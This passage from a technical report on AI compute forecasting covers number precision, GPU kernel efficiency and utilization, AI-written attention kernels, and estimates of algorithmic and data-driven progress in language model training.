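The trend may also miss some recent gains. If a developer trains in 8 bits without disclosing it, Epoch AI's method underestimates its chips' peak speed by half. A future switch could have a much larger effect. If developers moved their largest runs from 16 bits to 4 over four years, peak speed per chip would grow about 1.9x a year during the switch, and growth would then return to about 1.36x a year. Training compute in FLOP would rise just as fast, because a 4-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. An analyst forecasting capability would have to subtract the quality lost to lower precision separately.

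## Kernels, utilization and engineering maturity

A chip reaches its peak speed only when its arithmetic circuits are never idle. In most large training runs they are idle more than half the time, so better software can get much more work out of the same chips.

### What keeps a chip waiting

A chip holds most of its data in a large main memory and copies what it needs into a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic circuits. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) reports a peak of 835 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 3.9 trillion bytes per second for one version of the H100. The chip can therefore do about 214 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. A calculation that needs fewer operations per byte leaves the circuits idle part of the time.

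Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 1,365 operations per byte moved, so memory bandwidth doesn't limit its speed. Doubling every number in a matrix takes only one operation for every four bytes moved, which limits the chip to about 0.1% of its peak speed. Training involves many steps of both kinds.

Large runs also lose time because developers split a model across many chips, which then have to exchange intermediate results and corrections to the parameters. Some chips also have to wait for others to finish. If a developer divides a model's layers among four groups of chips and passes 12 batches of text through them in sequence, the last batch comes out after 15 steps. Each group works in only 12 of those steps, so the chips are idle 20% of the time.

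### FlashAttention step by step

Attention is the part of a Transformer that lets each token use information from other tokens. For a text of N tokens, it computes an N × N table of scores. It then turns each row into weights that add up to 1 (an operation called softmax) and uses them to average information from the other tokens. Standard programs write the whole table to main memory and read it back between steps.

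Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, combined the steps into one kernel that never writes the table to main memory:

1. The kernel splits the inputs into blocks small enough for the fast memory.
2. It loads a few blocks, computes their scores and immediately uses them to update a partial result.
3. For each row, it stores the largest score so far and a running sum, which let it correct the partial result as new blocks arrive.
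4. When training later needs the scores again to work out corrections to the parameters, the kernel recomputes them from the inputs.

The third step is needed because softmax divides by a total over the whole row. Suppose the first block contains the scores 1 and 2, and the second contains 3. After the first block, the largest score is 2 and the running sum is e^(1−2) + e^(2−2), or 1.37. When the kernel reaches the 3, it multiplies the old sum by e^(2−3) and adds e^(3−3), which gives 1.50. Processing the whole row at once would give the same total, so the method is exact.

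Dao and colleagues measured the effect on a medium-sized GPT-2 model, using an A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main memory traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but ran 5.7 times as fast. This gain would not show up in a measure of progress that counts only FLOP.

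A faster attention kernel speeds up a whole training run less than it speeds up attention itself, and the gain depends on what the kernel replaces. GPT-2 trained up to 3 times as fast as with two widely used programs, but BERT-large, which reads shorter texts, trained only 15% faster than the existing speed record. If attention takes 20% of the training time, even an infinitely fast attention kernel would make the run only 1.25 times as fast.

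The saving in memory traffic also has a mathematical limit. Dao and colleagues proved that FlashAttention's traffic grows in proportion to N²d²/M, where N is the number of tokens, d is the number of values per token in each attention calculation, and M is the size of the fast memory. They also proved that no exact method can improve on this growth rate for every size of fast memory. Another ninefold cut would probably require larger fast memories or a different kind of attention.

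### Utilization and its ceiling

Utilization combines all these losses into one number. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) gives the usual definition, which for a whole cluster is:

utilization = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip)

A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If 1,000 H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, process a million tokens per second, utilization is 42%.

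Raising utilization from 40% to 60% makes the same chips 1.5 times as productive and leaves at most a further 1.67x gain before utilization reaches 100%. The practical ceiling is lower. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports training at 558 trillion FLOP per second on each H100, or 56% of the theoretical peak, and cites 794.5 trillion as the fastest that matrix multiplication runs on this chip in practice. The remaining possible speedup is therefore 1.4x, compared with 1.8x if measured against the theoretical peak.

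The 100% ceiling on utilization applies only within one number format. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares 4-bit training with a chip's 16-bit peak, so utilization by that measure can exceed 100%.

Published utilization figures can also differ in what they count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recompute them later. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 GB200 chips with a utilization of 26%, or 33% if the recomputation is included. The lower figure is the right one for measuring progress, because the repeated work doesn't train the model further.

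### Published utilization since 2019

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a model with 405 billion parameters, describes the best-documented large run. *FlashAttention* (Stanford CRFM, 2023) and *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) report peak speeds from their smaller tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a recent run on Nvidia's B300.

| Run | Year of figure | Chips | Utilization |
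|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (the rough estimate used earlier) | 2019 | 32 TPU v3 | 11% |
| GPT-style models with FlashAttention | 2023 | A100 | up to 56% |
| GPT-style models with FlashAttention-2 | 2023 | A100 | up to 72% |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 8,192 H100 | 43% |
| Llama 3 405B, long texts | 2024 | 16,384 H100 | 38% |
| Deep Ignorance models | 2025 | H100 | 56% |
| nanochat | 2026 | 8 H100 | 50% |
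| Model for generating images and video | 2026 | 256 GB200 | 26% |
| Beam | 2026 | B300 | 21% |

Utilization does not rise steadily after GPT-2, and the newest chips have the lowest figures. Beam's average falls to 18% when it includes the slow period after each restart. But a B300's peak is so high that 21% of it is about 470 trillion FLOP per second. That is 1.1 times the useful work Meta got from each H100 (430 trillion), from a chip with 2.3 times the peak speed.

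Beam's design may explain part of the loss. The model uses only some of its parameters for each token, which reduces arithmetic but tends to require more data movement per operation. A developer may reasonably accept lower utilization in exchange for fewer FLOP. An analyst who credits the algorithm with the whole saving should also count the fall in utilization against it.

Epoch AI estimates from 22 models that utilization grew 1.1x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0x to 1.2x, so the trend is consistent with almost no growth. If utilization did rise 1.1x a year from 40%, it would reach 80% in a little over seven years. The table gives little reason to expect that, and forecasting flat utilization seems at least as reasonable.

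### Upkeep: running to stay in place

Utilization has barely risen despite years of hard work by engineers. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes compares them to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Much of their work only restores utilization lost to new chips and larger clusters, so it doesn't show up in efficiency trends.

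The later versions of FlashAttention are a clear example. *FlashAttention-2* (Stanford CRFM, 2023) reports that the first version reached only 25–40% of the A100's peak. Dao's rewrite roughly doubled that. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the rewrite reached only 35% of the H100's peak, and presents a third version that was 1.5 to 2 times as fast. The B200 can't run the third version, so Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues had to start again in *FlashAttention-4* (2026).

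| Chip | Peak, 16-bit (trillion FLOP per second) | Previous version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 25–40% | up to 73% |
| H100 | 989 | 35% | up to 75% |
| B200 | 2,250 | does not run | up to 71% |

Between FlashAttention-2 and FlashAttention-4, the best attention speed rose 7.0-fold, from 230 to 1,613 trillion FLOP per second, while the chips' peak speed rose 7.2-fold. An account of progress would therefore attribute the whole gain to hardware, although developers using FlashAttention-2 on the H100 would have received only about half of the chip's advantage. Developers did have alternatives to FlashAttention. On the B200, FlashAttention-4 was only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as a 2025 version of cuDNN, Nvidia's own library of kernels, and newer versions of cuDNN have caught up.

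Old kernels lose efficiency on new chips because the parts of a chip improve at different rates. The B200 doubled the speed of matrix multiplication in each of its processors but not the speed of the unit that computes exponentials, which softmax needs. For one typical block of attention, the matrix work takes 1,024 clock cycles on the B200 and would take 2,048 at the H100's rate. The exponentials take 1,024 on either chip, so they used to fit easily within the time for the matrix work but now take just as long. Zadouri and colleagues moved some of the exponentials to other circuits, using an approximate formula. Nvidia's next chip, the B300, doubled the speed of the exponential unit, which makes that workaround less useful.

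A forecast based on rising peak speeds therefore assumes that this kind of engineering will continue. Gundlach adds that much of it makes larger models practical rather than making existing ones cheaper.

### Maturation on a fixed setup

Engineers can make much larger gains when the chips and the training task stay the same. Byrnes guesses that optimization could make a crude first program about 20 times as fast, and that a gain of about threefold might still remain many months later, after the easy improvements are done. These gains are one-time because they approach the limits of that setup.

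GPT-2 provides a rough check on the larger guess. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training GPT-2 became 707 times as fast between 2019 and 2026 on fixed hardware, with FLOP savings of about 1.6x to 1.7x a year. Over seven years those savings multiply to between 27 and 41, which leaves a factor of 17 to 26 for faster code and lower precision. Gundlach's residual for the actual runs of 2019 and 2024 was only about 2.25, or 4.5 with the lower peak speed. Both results can be right, because software from 2019 would leave most of a modern chip's capacity unused, but OpenAI ran it on a chip from the same period.

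### How gains arrive in the nanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun holds the chips and the target loss fixed, so its records show maturation directly. According to METR, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain. Ideas taken directly from existing papers or software contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest a factor of 1.6. More than half of the progress, on a log scale, came from adopting known methods. Inventions became more common as fewer known methods were left to adopt. One of the first 20 records relied on an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

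Gundlach separated algorithmic gains from kernel and system gains by estimating, with the help of AI models, how many FLOP each record used. Nearly all of the speed-up came from using fewer FLOP. Everything else contributed about 1.1x over the whole contest, or roughly 3% of the speed-up on a log scale. Gundlach points out that the starting program was already well optimized and used FlashAttention, so most of the kernel gains had come before the contest began.

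The 1.1x is a net figure and probably understates the gain from kernel work. One record gained 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a tool that generates fast kernels for different attention patterns, and another gained 9% from a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the program uses. Together, those two steps multiply to about 1.4x. Some of the FlexAttention gain may have come from skipping unneeded attention, which saves FLOP. Other algorithmic changes may have made the program use the chips less efficiently, so that faster kernels only made up the loss. The FLOP estimates are too rough to tell these explanations apart.

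### Do AI-written kernels raise the ceiling?

The strongest test so far is on attention, where human experts had already spent months on each version. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 improve an attention kernel for the B200 for seven days without human help. The agent explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions. The best version reached 1,668 trillion FLOP per second, up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 3.5% faster than cuDNN. On shorter texts without masking (which hides later tokens), the differences were within measurement noise.

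That speed is 74% of the chip's peak, compared with 71% for FlashAttention-4. Even well-tuned matrix multiplication reached only 80–90% of peak on the H100. If the B200 is similar, a better agent could gain at most another 1.1x to 1.2x. People have found improvements of a similar size. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average gain of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4.

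Gains are usually larger when the starting kernel is weaker. For a less common kind of attention, Chen and colleagues' agent produced a kernel up to 4.1 times as fast as an existing open-source one. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), AI agents got a twofold gain over FlashAttention-4 on very short B200 tasks, but most of it came from cutting kernel launch overhead, and the kernels themselves ran at nearly the same speed.

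AI contributions to the speedrun have been similarly modest. Of the four records from late 2025 and early 2026 that METR credits partly to AI agents, two were kernel improvements, and none of the four ideas ranked as deep. In June 2026 an AI system from the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to a post collected in Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026). Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs by AI agents on a separate track that counts training steps, so faster kernels don't help. The agents cut that track's record from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

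So far, AI-written kernels mostly help developers reach the ceiling sooner. Chen and colleagues' agent adapted its kernel to another common form of attention in only 30 minutes. This speed is valuable when chips change every few years. Suppose a new chip arrives every two years, and its kernels start at 35% of peak and eventually reach 75%. If engineers need a year to make that improvement, the average over the two years is 55%. If AI makes it in a month, the average is 73%, a 1.33-fold gain. Later chips would keep that higher average, but instant kernel writing could raise it only to 75%.

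## Algorithms: one-time inventions whose gains grow with compute

Faster chips and kernels let a developer do more FLOP in the same time, while better algorithms reduce the FLOP a model needs. For several years the standard estimate was that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Later experiments suggest that much of this progress came from two changes whose benefits grew as training runs got larger. If so, algorithmic progress would have been slower without the growth in compute.

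### The eight-month estimate

Ho and colleagues collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, all on a few standard test texts. They then fitted a scaling law that includes the passage of time:

L = A / (N × e^(g × t))^α + B / (D × e^(h × t))^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and t is the number of years since a reference date. If g is 0.5, a model released a year later performs as if it had e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as many parameters. h is the corresponding rate for data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so better algorithms raise effective compute at the rate g + h.

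The central estimate is that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, the slow end of that interval compounds to a 190-fold gain and the fast end to a 17-million-fold gain. Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but warn that they never directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

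The interval is wide partly because newer models tend to have both better algorithms and more compute, so it is hard to tell which lowered the loss. The result also depends on the exact formula. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions, and the ten that predicted best gave halving times from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

The formula assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Image recognition research had already produced some evidence against this. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that an earlier estimate of the pace of progress could vary about tenfold, depending on whether researchers chose an easy or a difficult target score. Progress looked slower with an easy target because old methods could reach it with only a little more compute than newer ones.

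### Do differences between developers bias the estimate?

The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could bias the result, because developers choose how much to scale up after seeing how good their algorithms are.

If developers with better algorithms use less data because they are already ahead, the dataset will contain models that do well with little data, which makes data look less useful than it is. The regression then attributes more of the improvement to the calendar year and overstates algorithmic progress. If the best developers also use the most data, the regression understates it. In Whitfill's simulations, with a correlation of 0.5 in either direction, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 93% in the first case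 and 16.5% in the second.

The data exponent β gives a hint about which case applies. It is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' regression. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so as a rough estimate it could be nine times too high. If that held for the whole estimate, the halving time would be about six years instead of eight months. Whitfill cautions that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data.

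In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) ran a later regression that allows for lasting differences between developers, using the scores of 809 models on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did, so Whitfill was right that developers differ. But the progress they shared between early 2023 and late 2024 was still equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or about 3.5-fold a year measured between the midpoints of the first and last periods.

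This doesn't fully answer the objection. Even after the researchers controlled for the developer and the release date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Developers could still be choosing how much compute to use based on these differences in efficiency.

### The range of later estimates

The highest estimates come from measuring how quickly developers catch up with a capability that someone has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, covers models released between 2023 and 2025. For each capability level, it fits a trend line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median trend line and about 60-fold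 a year on a weighted average of the lines.

Those lines are based on very few models. The rates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, depending on the capability level. Removing two models with unusually large training runs lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold but leaves the median at 16-fold.

Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which had to exist first. Catch-up rates therefore help forecast when a capability will take little compute to reproduce, but they overstate how fast the frontier can advance.

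At the other end of the range, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compares published training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in a controlled experiment with training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer recipes and data together gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, and newer recipes alone gave a 1.24-fold gain a year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
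| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Recipes alone, small training runs | 1.24 | 1.19–1.29 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstruction from experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | depends on extrapolation |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 1.5–64 (with updated data) |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores, 2022–2025 | about 3.5 | not given as a yearly rate |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability index | 6 | 2–50 |
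| MIRI | Catch-up, all stages of training | 20 (overall guess) | 2–200 |

Epoch AI's Ho guesses that software progress across all stages of training is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to explain by algorithms alone, since the two models are fairly similar in design. Better data probably accounts for much of the gain. Another explanation is that some algorithms save proportionally more compute in larger runs.

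### What happens when researchers remove the improvements

Gundlach and colleagues began testing this explanation with ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they removed one improvement and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each layer's main calculation, not after it | 1.87 |
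| AdamW, a newer optimizer, in place of basic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the size of each training step | under 1.05 |

These gains overlap. The researchers built a "retro" Transformer by reversing four changes at once. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the fitted curves showed that the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. When the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer is included, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. An estimate of progress that multiplies gains from separate papers could therefore be nearly three times too high.

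One possible reason is that the parts of a modern model suit each other, so putting one old part back does more damage than that part did in the original design. Some of the gap may also be noise. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives the modern Transformer a 2.7-fold advantage over the retro one, much closer to the prediction.

Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the 7.9-fold gain by rough estimates from other papers for three improvements they didn't test: 2 for mixture of experts (a design that uses only some of the model's parameters for each token), 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The result is a 76-fold gain, about 1/290 of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold figure.

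### LSTMs against Transformers at different scales

To see whether scale could close that gap, the researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million to between 20 and 30 million parameters. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute:

| Model | Exponent (how fast the avoidable loss falls with compute) |
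|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |

The two Transformers improve with compute at nearly the same rate, so the changes since 2017 mostly give a constant gain. The LSTM improves more slowly. It needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. At 2017 compute levels, the Transformer's advantage is about 77-fold, based on the fitted curves.

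The second scale-dependent change corrected how developers split compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling laws implied that developers should use most of any extra compute for larger models and relatively little for more data. In 2022 the Chinchilla team found that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate. If the Chinchilla law is correct, Gundlach and colleagues' formula implies that the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023.

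Extrapolating everything to that level of compute gives the total of 3,360-fold:

| Change | Factor at 2023 compute | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Much of this gain appeared without any new invention. Excluding the assumed twofold gain from mixture of experts, the modern Transformer was 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 compute and about 1,700 times as efficient at 2023 compute. This 22-fold increase came from running the same two methods at a larger scale.

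### Why the gain grows

The LSTM needs about 98 times more compute to go from 3.4 to 2.5 above the floor, while the Transformer needs only 27 times more. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of 98/27, or about 3.6, which matches the rise from 7.9 to 29.

In general, suppose that the avoidable loss is A × C^(−a) under the old method and B × C^(−b) under the new one, where C is training compute and b is larger than a. If the old method uses compute C and the new one reaches the same loss with C′, then:

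A × C^(−a) = B × C′^(−b)

Solving for C′ gives a value proportional to C^(a/b). The compute-equivalent gain, C/C′, therefore grows as C^(1 − a/b), which is C^0.28 when a = 0.067 and b = 0.093.

This describes how the gain grows with the old method's compute, but developers are scaling up the new method. In terms of the new method's compute, the gain grows as C′^(b/a − 1), or C′^0.39. Epoch AI read gains of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP from the curves in the first version of the study. These readings imply an exponent of log(26/6.3) / log(30), or 0.42, which agrees well with the revised fits.

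If the exponent is 0.42 and training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the gain grows 4.1^0.42, or 1.8-fold, a year with no new invention. The table shows other growth rates, including the fivefold yearly growth since 2020 that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports for frontier language models:

| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in the gain | Growth in the gain over four years |
|---|---|---|
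| 5x | 2.0x | 15x |
| 4.1x | 1.8x | 11x |
| 2.5x | 1.5x | 4.7x |
| 1.5x | 1.2x | 2.0x |
| None | None | None |

A slowdown in compute would therefore also slow measured software progress. Suppose that an eight-month halving time, or 2.8-fold progress a year, includes a 1.8-fold gain from existing algorithms as compute grows. New inventions then contribute the other 1.56-fold. If compute growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, the gain from existing algorithms falls to 1.19-fold. Software progress then falls to 1.56 × 1.19, or about 1.9-fold, and effective compute grows 2.8-fold a year. A forecaster who assumed that software progress would continue at 2.8-fold would expect effective compute to grow 4.2-fold a year. Over four years, that forecaster would predict more than 300-fold growth instead of roughly 60-fold.

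### Choosing a reference method

The 1.8-fold growth appears only in comparison with the LSTM, not with an ordinary Transformer. Both descriptions give the same forecast if the analyst uses one reference method throughout.

With the revised exponents and compute growing 4.1-fold a year, effective compute in Transformer units also grows 4.1-fold, and the Transformer's scaling law predicts a 12% fall in avoidable loss. In LSTM units, effective compute grows 7.1-fold, but the LSTM's scaling law is flatter and also predicts a 12% fall. An analyst who puts the 7.1-fold growth into the Transformer's scaling law will wrongly predict a 17% fall, because that law already includes the Transformer's growing advantage and the analyst has counted it twice.

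The Chinchilla correction carries the same risk. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a gain of about 130-fold at 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 3.7-fold in 2023. A developer that still followed Kaplan's rule would waste over 99% of the compute in such a run. Developers who have already switched can't gain by switching again, so the growth from 3.7 to 130 doesn't belong in a forecast of their progress. The best baseline for a forecast is the strongest method already in use on the forecast date.

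### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM runs used at most about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 3,360-fold total applies to runs five orders of magnitude larger. Small errors in the exponents change the total a lot when extrapolated that far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value, and the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain on a log scale in every case, so that finding is more robust than the total.

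The comparison could also be unfair to the LSTM. The researchers used a single-layer version, which beat a two-layer version at every size they tested, and tuned its learning rate as carefully as the Transformer's. But they found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas the field has spent years learning to scale Transformers. Better settings might make the LSTM improve faster with compute. On the other hand, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and Ho and colleagues note that Transformers may have a larger advantage on longer texts.

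Results from the original Transformer paper provide a check at a larger scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares the training compute of the first Transformers with that of earlier translation systems that performed about as well or slightly worse. The smaller Transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the comparable earlier system used 23 times as much. For the larger Transformer, which used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the ratio was 52. Those two points again imply an exponent of about 0.42. The agreement may be partly luck, since the two comparisons use different translation tasks and both older systems combined several models. Still, the gains are of the expected size and, as expected, grow with compute.

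Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models that also found steeper scaling for Transformers than for LSTMs, but several other studies found that changing the architecture or optimizer had little effect on the scaling exponent.

Mixture of experts may be another scale-dependent change. The reconstruction gives it a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ too much to give a reliable exponent, but if either is roughly right, scale-dependent changes account for more than 88% of the total.

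The experiments also leave out better data and everything after pretraining. These omissions may explain part of the 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and Ho and colleagues' 22,000, and they matter more for recent progress. Epoch AI's Ho notes that capabilities improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain.

### What scale dependence implies for new inventions

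Given Gundlach and colleagues' results, analysts can attribute less past progress to a steady stream of inventions. Forethought, a research organisation, used the higher totals in the study's first version to compare progress since 2017 with and without growth in compute. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of that slower progress came from a single change, the switch to the Transformer.

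The 1.24-fold yearly gain from training recipes may be a better estimate of the gain from smaller inventions, because every recipe in that experiment used a Transformer. It is probably too low for frontier models, since the experiment was too small to show the benefits of some improvements. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* argues that much research on model design was valuable because it made larger runs possible. For example, some changes keep training stable as models grow. They save little compute in a small run that was already stable, but without them the growth in training compute might have stalled.

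Forethought thinks the evidence could point either way on whether algorithmic progress would be slow if compute stopped growing. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than the eight-month estimate suggests, which is a reason to expect slower progress in future. But if each new level of compute makes a different set of inventions worthwhile, the past is a weaker guide to what researchers will find next. Runs of 10²⁷ FLOP or more might offer many improvements that nobody could have noticed at 10²², or very few.

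Growing compute also makes scale-dependent inventions easier to find. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026, even a badly built one might now beat an LSTM by a factor of 100. Its advantage was smaller in 2017, so researchers could more easily have mistaken it for the effect of poor settings in the LSTM. Forethought concludes that algorithmic progress would be hard to hold back while training runs keep growing. A limit on the size of training runs would be more effective than the eight-month estimate implies, because it would also hold back the gains from algorithms that developers already have.

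Researchers disagree about how much compute it takes to discover such inventions. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the most valuable ones can look useless or even harmful in small experiments. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, seemed to offer little when researchers first tested it on small models in 2019, but became important as models grew. Tom Davidson, who helped introduce the compute-equivalent gain, replies that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though researchers now run fewer experiments at the scale of the largest training runs. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s, far more compute than researchers had a few years ago.

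## Data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers have spent heavily on better data and post-training, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments left out. Since 2024, developers have also trained models to reason for longer before answering. All three can raise test scores without more pretraining compute, so analysts can easily count them as algorithmic progress.

### How much of algorithmic progress is data?

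In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that forecasters should divide progress among compute, algorithms and data, because much of what they call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Early language models learned from loosely selected web pages. Developers have since filtered those pages, paid scientists and doctors to write questions with worked answers, and used existing models to generate text on the subjects they want a new model to learn. They also use distillation, training a small model on a larger model's output.

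Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but scores far higher on benchmarks. Llama 2 may still know more about obscure old web forums, which benchmarks don't test. Epoch AI considers Millidge's argument the best case for this view. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and that Surge AI, a company that sells expert-written material, had over $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

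Neither kind of evidence measures how much compute better data saves. Qwen3's dataset was also much larger, so part of its lead comes from extra training compute, and spending on data shows only what developers expect it to be worth.

Millidge proposed testing this directly by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* later ran a small version of that test. The yearly gain was 1.57-fold from recipes and data together and 1.24-fold from recipes alone, which leaves about 1.27-fold for data, or 52% of the combined gain on a log scale. But the combined gain is only 15-fold over six years, while Epoch AI's guess of tenfold software progress a year implies a million-fold. Larger training runs, post-training and data aimed at particular benchmarks could explain some of that gap, or the guess could be much too high. Epoch AI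 itself is not convinced that the numbers can be reconciled.

The biggest gap in the evidence is about post-training data. Developers publish almost nothing about how much compute they use after pretraining, so outsiders can't work out how much compute a new set of expert answers saves.

### Which data gains can recur?

Filtering web data can reduce training compute only up to a limit. Suppose that only 10% of the tokens in an old dataset were useful for training, and that filtering raised this to 80%. The same learning would then take one-eighth of the compute, but perfect filtering could reduce compute only by another factor of 1.25. The real percentages are unknown, and which tokens are useful depends on what the developer wants the model to do. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which becomes a problem as training runs grow.

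Gains from paid expertise grow only while developers keep spending on it. They don't disappear when payments stop, because a developer can reuse the material in every later model. Millidge thought spending on data might be growing as fast as spending on compute, perhaps three- to fourfold a year, but didn't have good figures for it. A forecast that extends this source therefore needs an assumption about future spending, as a forecast of training compute does. It also needs an assumption about how far gains in one field carry over to others, because a thousand worked problems in organic chemistry may do little for a model's legal reasoning.

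AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that distillation can bring OpenAI's "mini" models close to the larger "teacher" models they learn from, at a fraction of the cost. A developer can repeat this with each new generation, but if the small model always needs about one-thirtieth of its teacher's compute, that factor of 30 is a one-time gain, and small models then improve only as fast as their teachers. Epoch AI also points out that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper without giving developers more advanced ones.

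Synthetic text has the same limit when a new model just imitates the old one. It can go further when a computer can check the answers, because the developer can keep only the correct ones, even if an existing model produces them occasionally rather than reliably.

### Why catch-up estimates range from 3x to 60x a year

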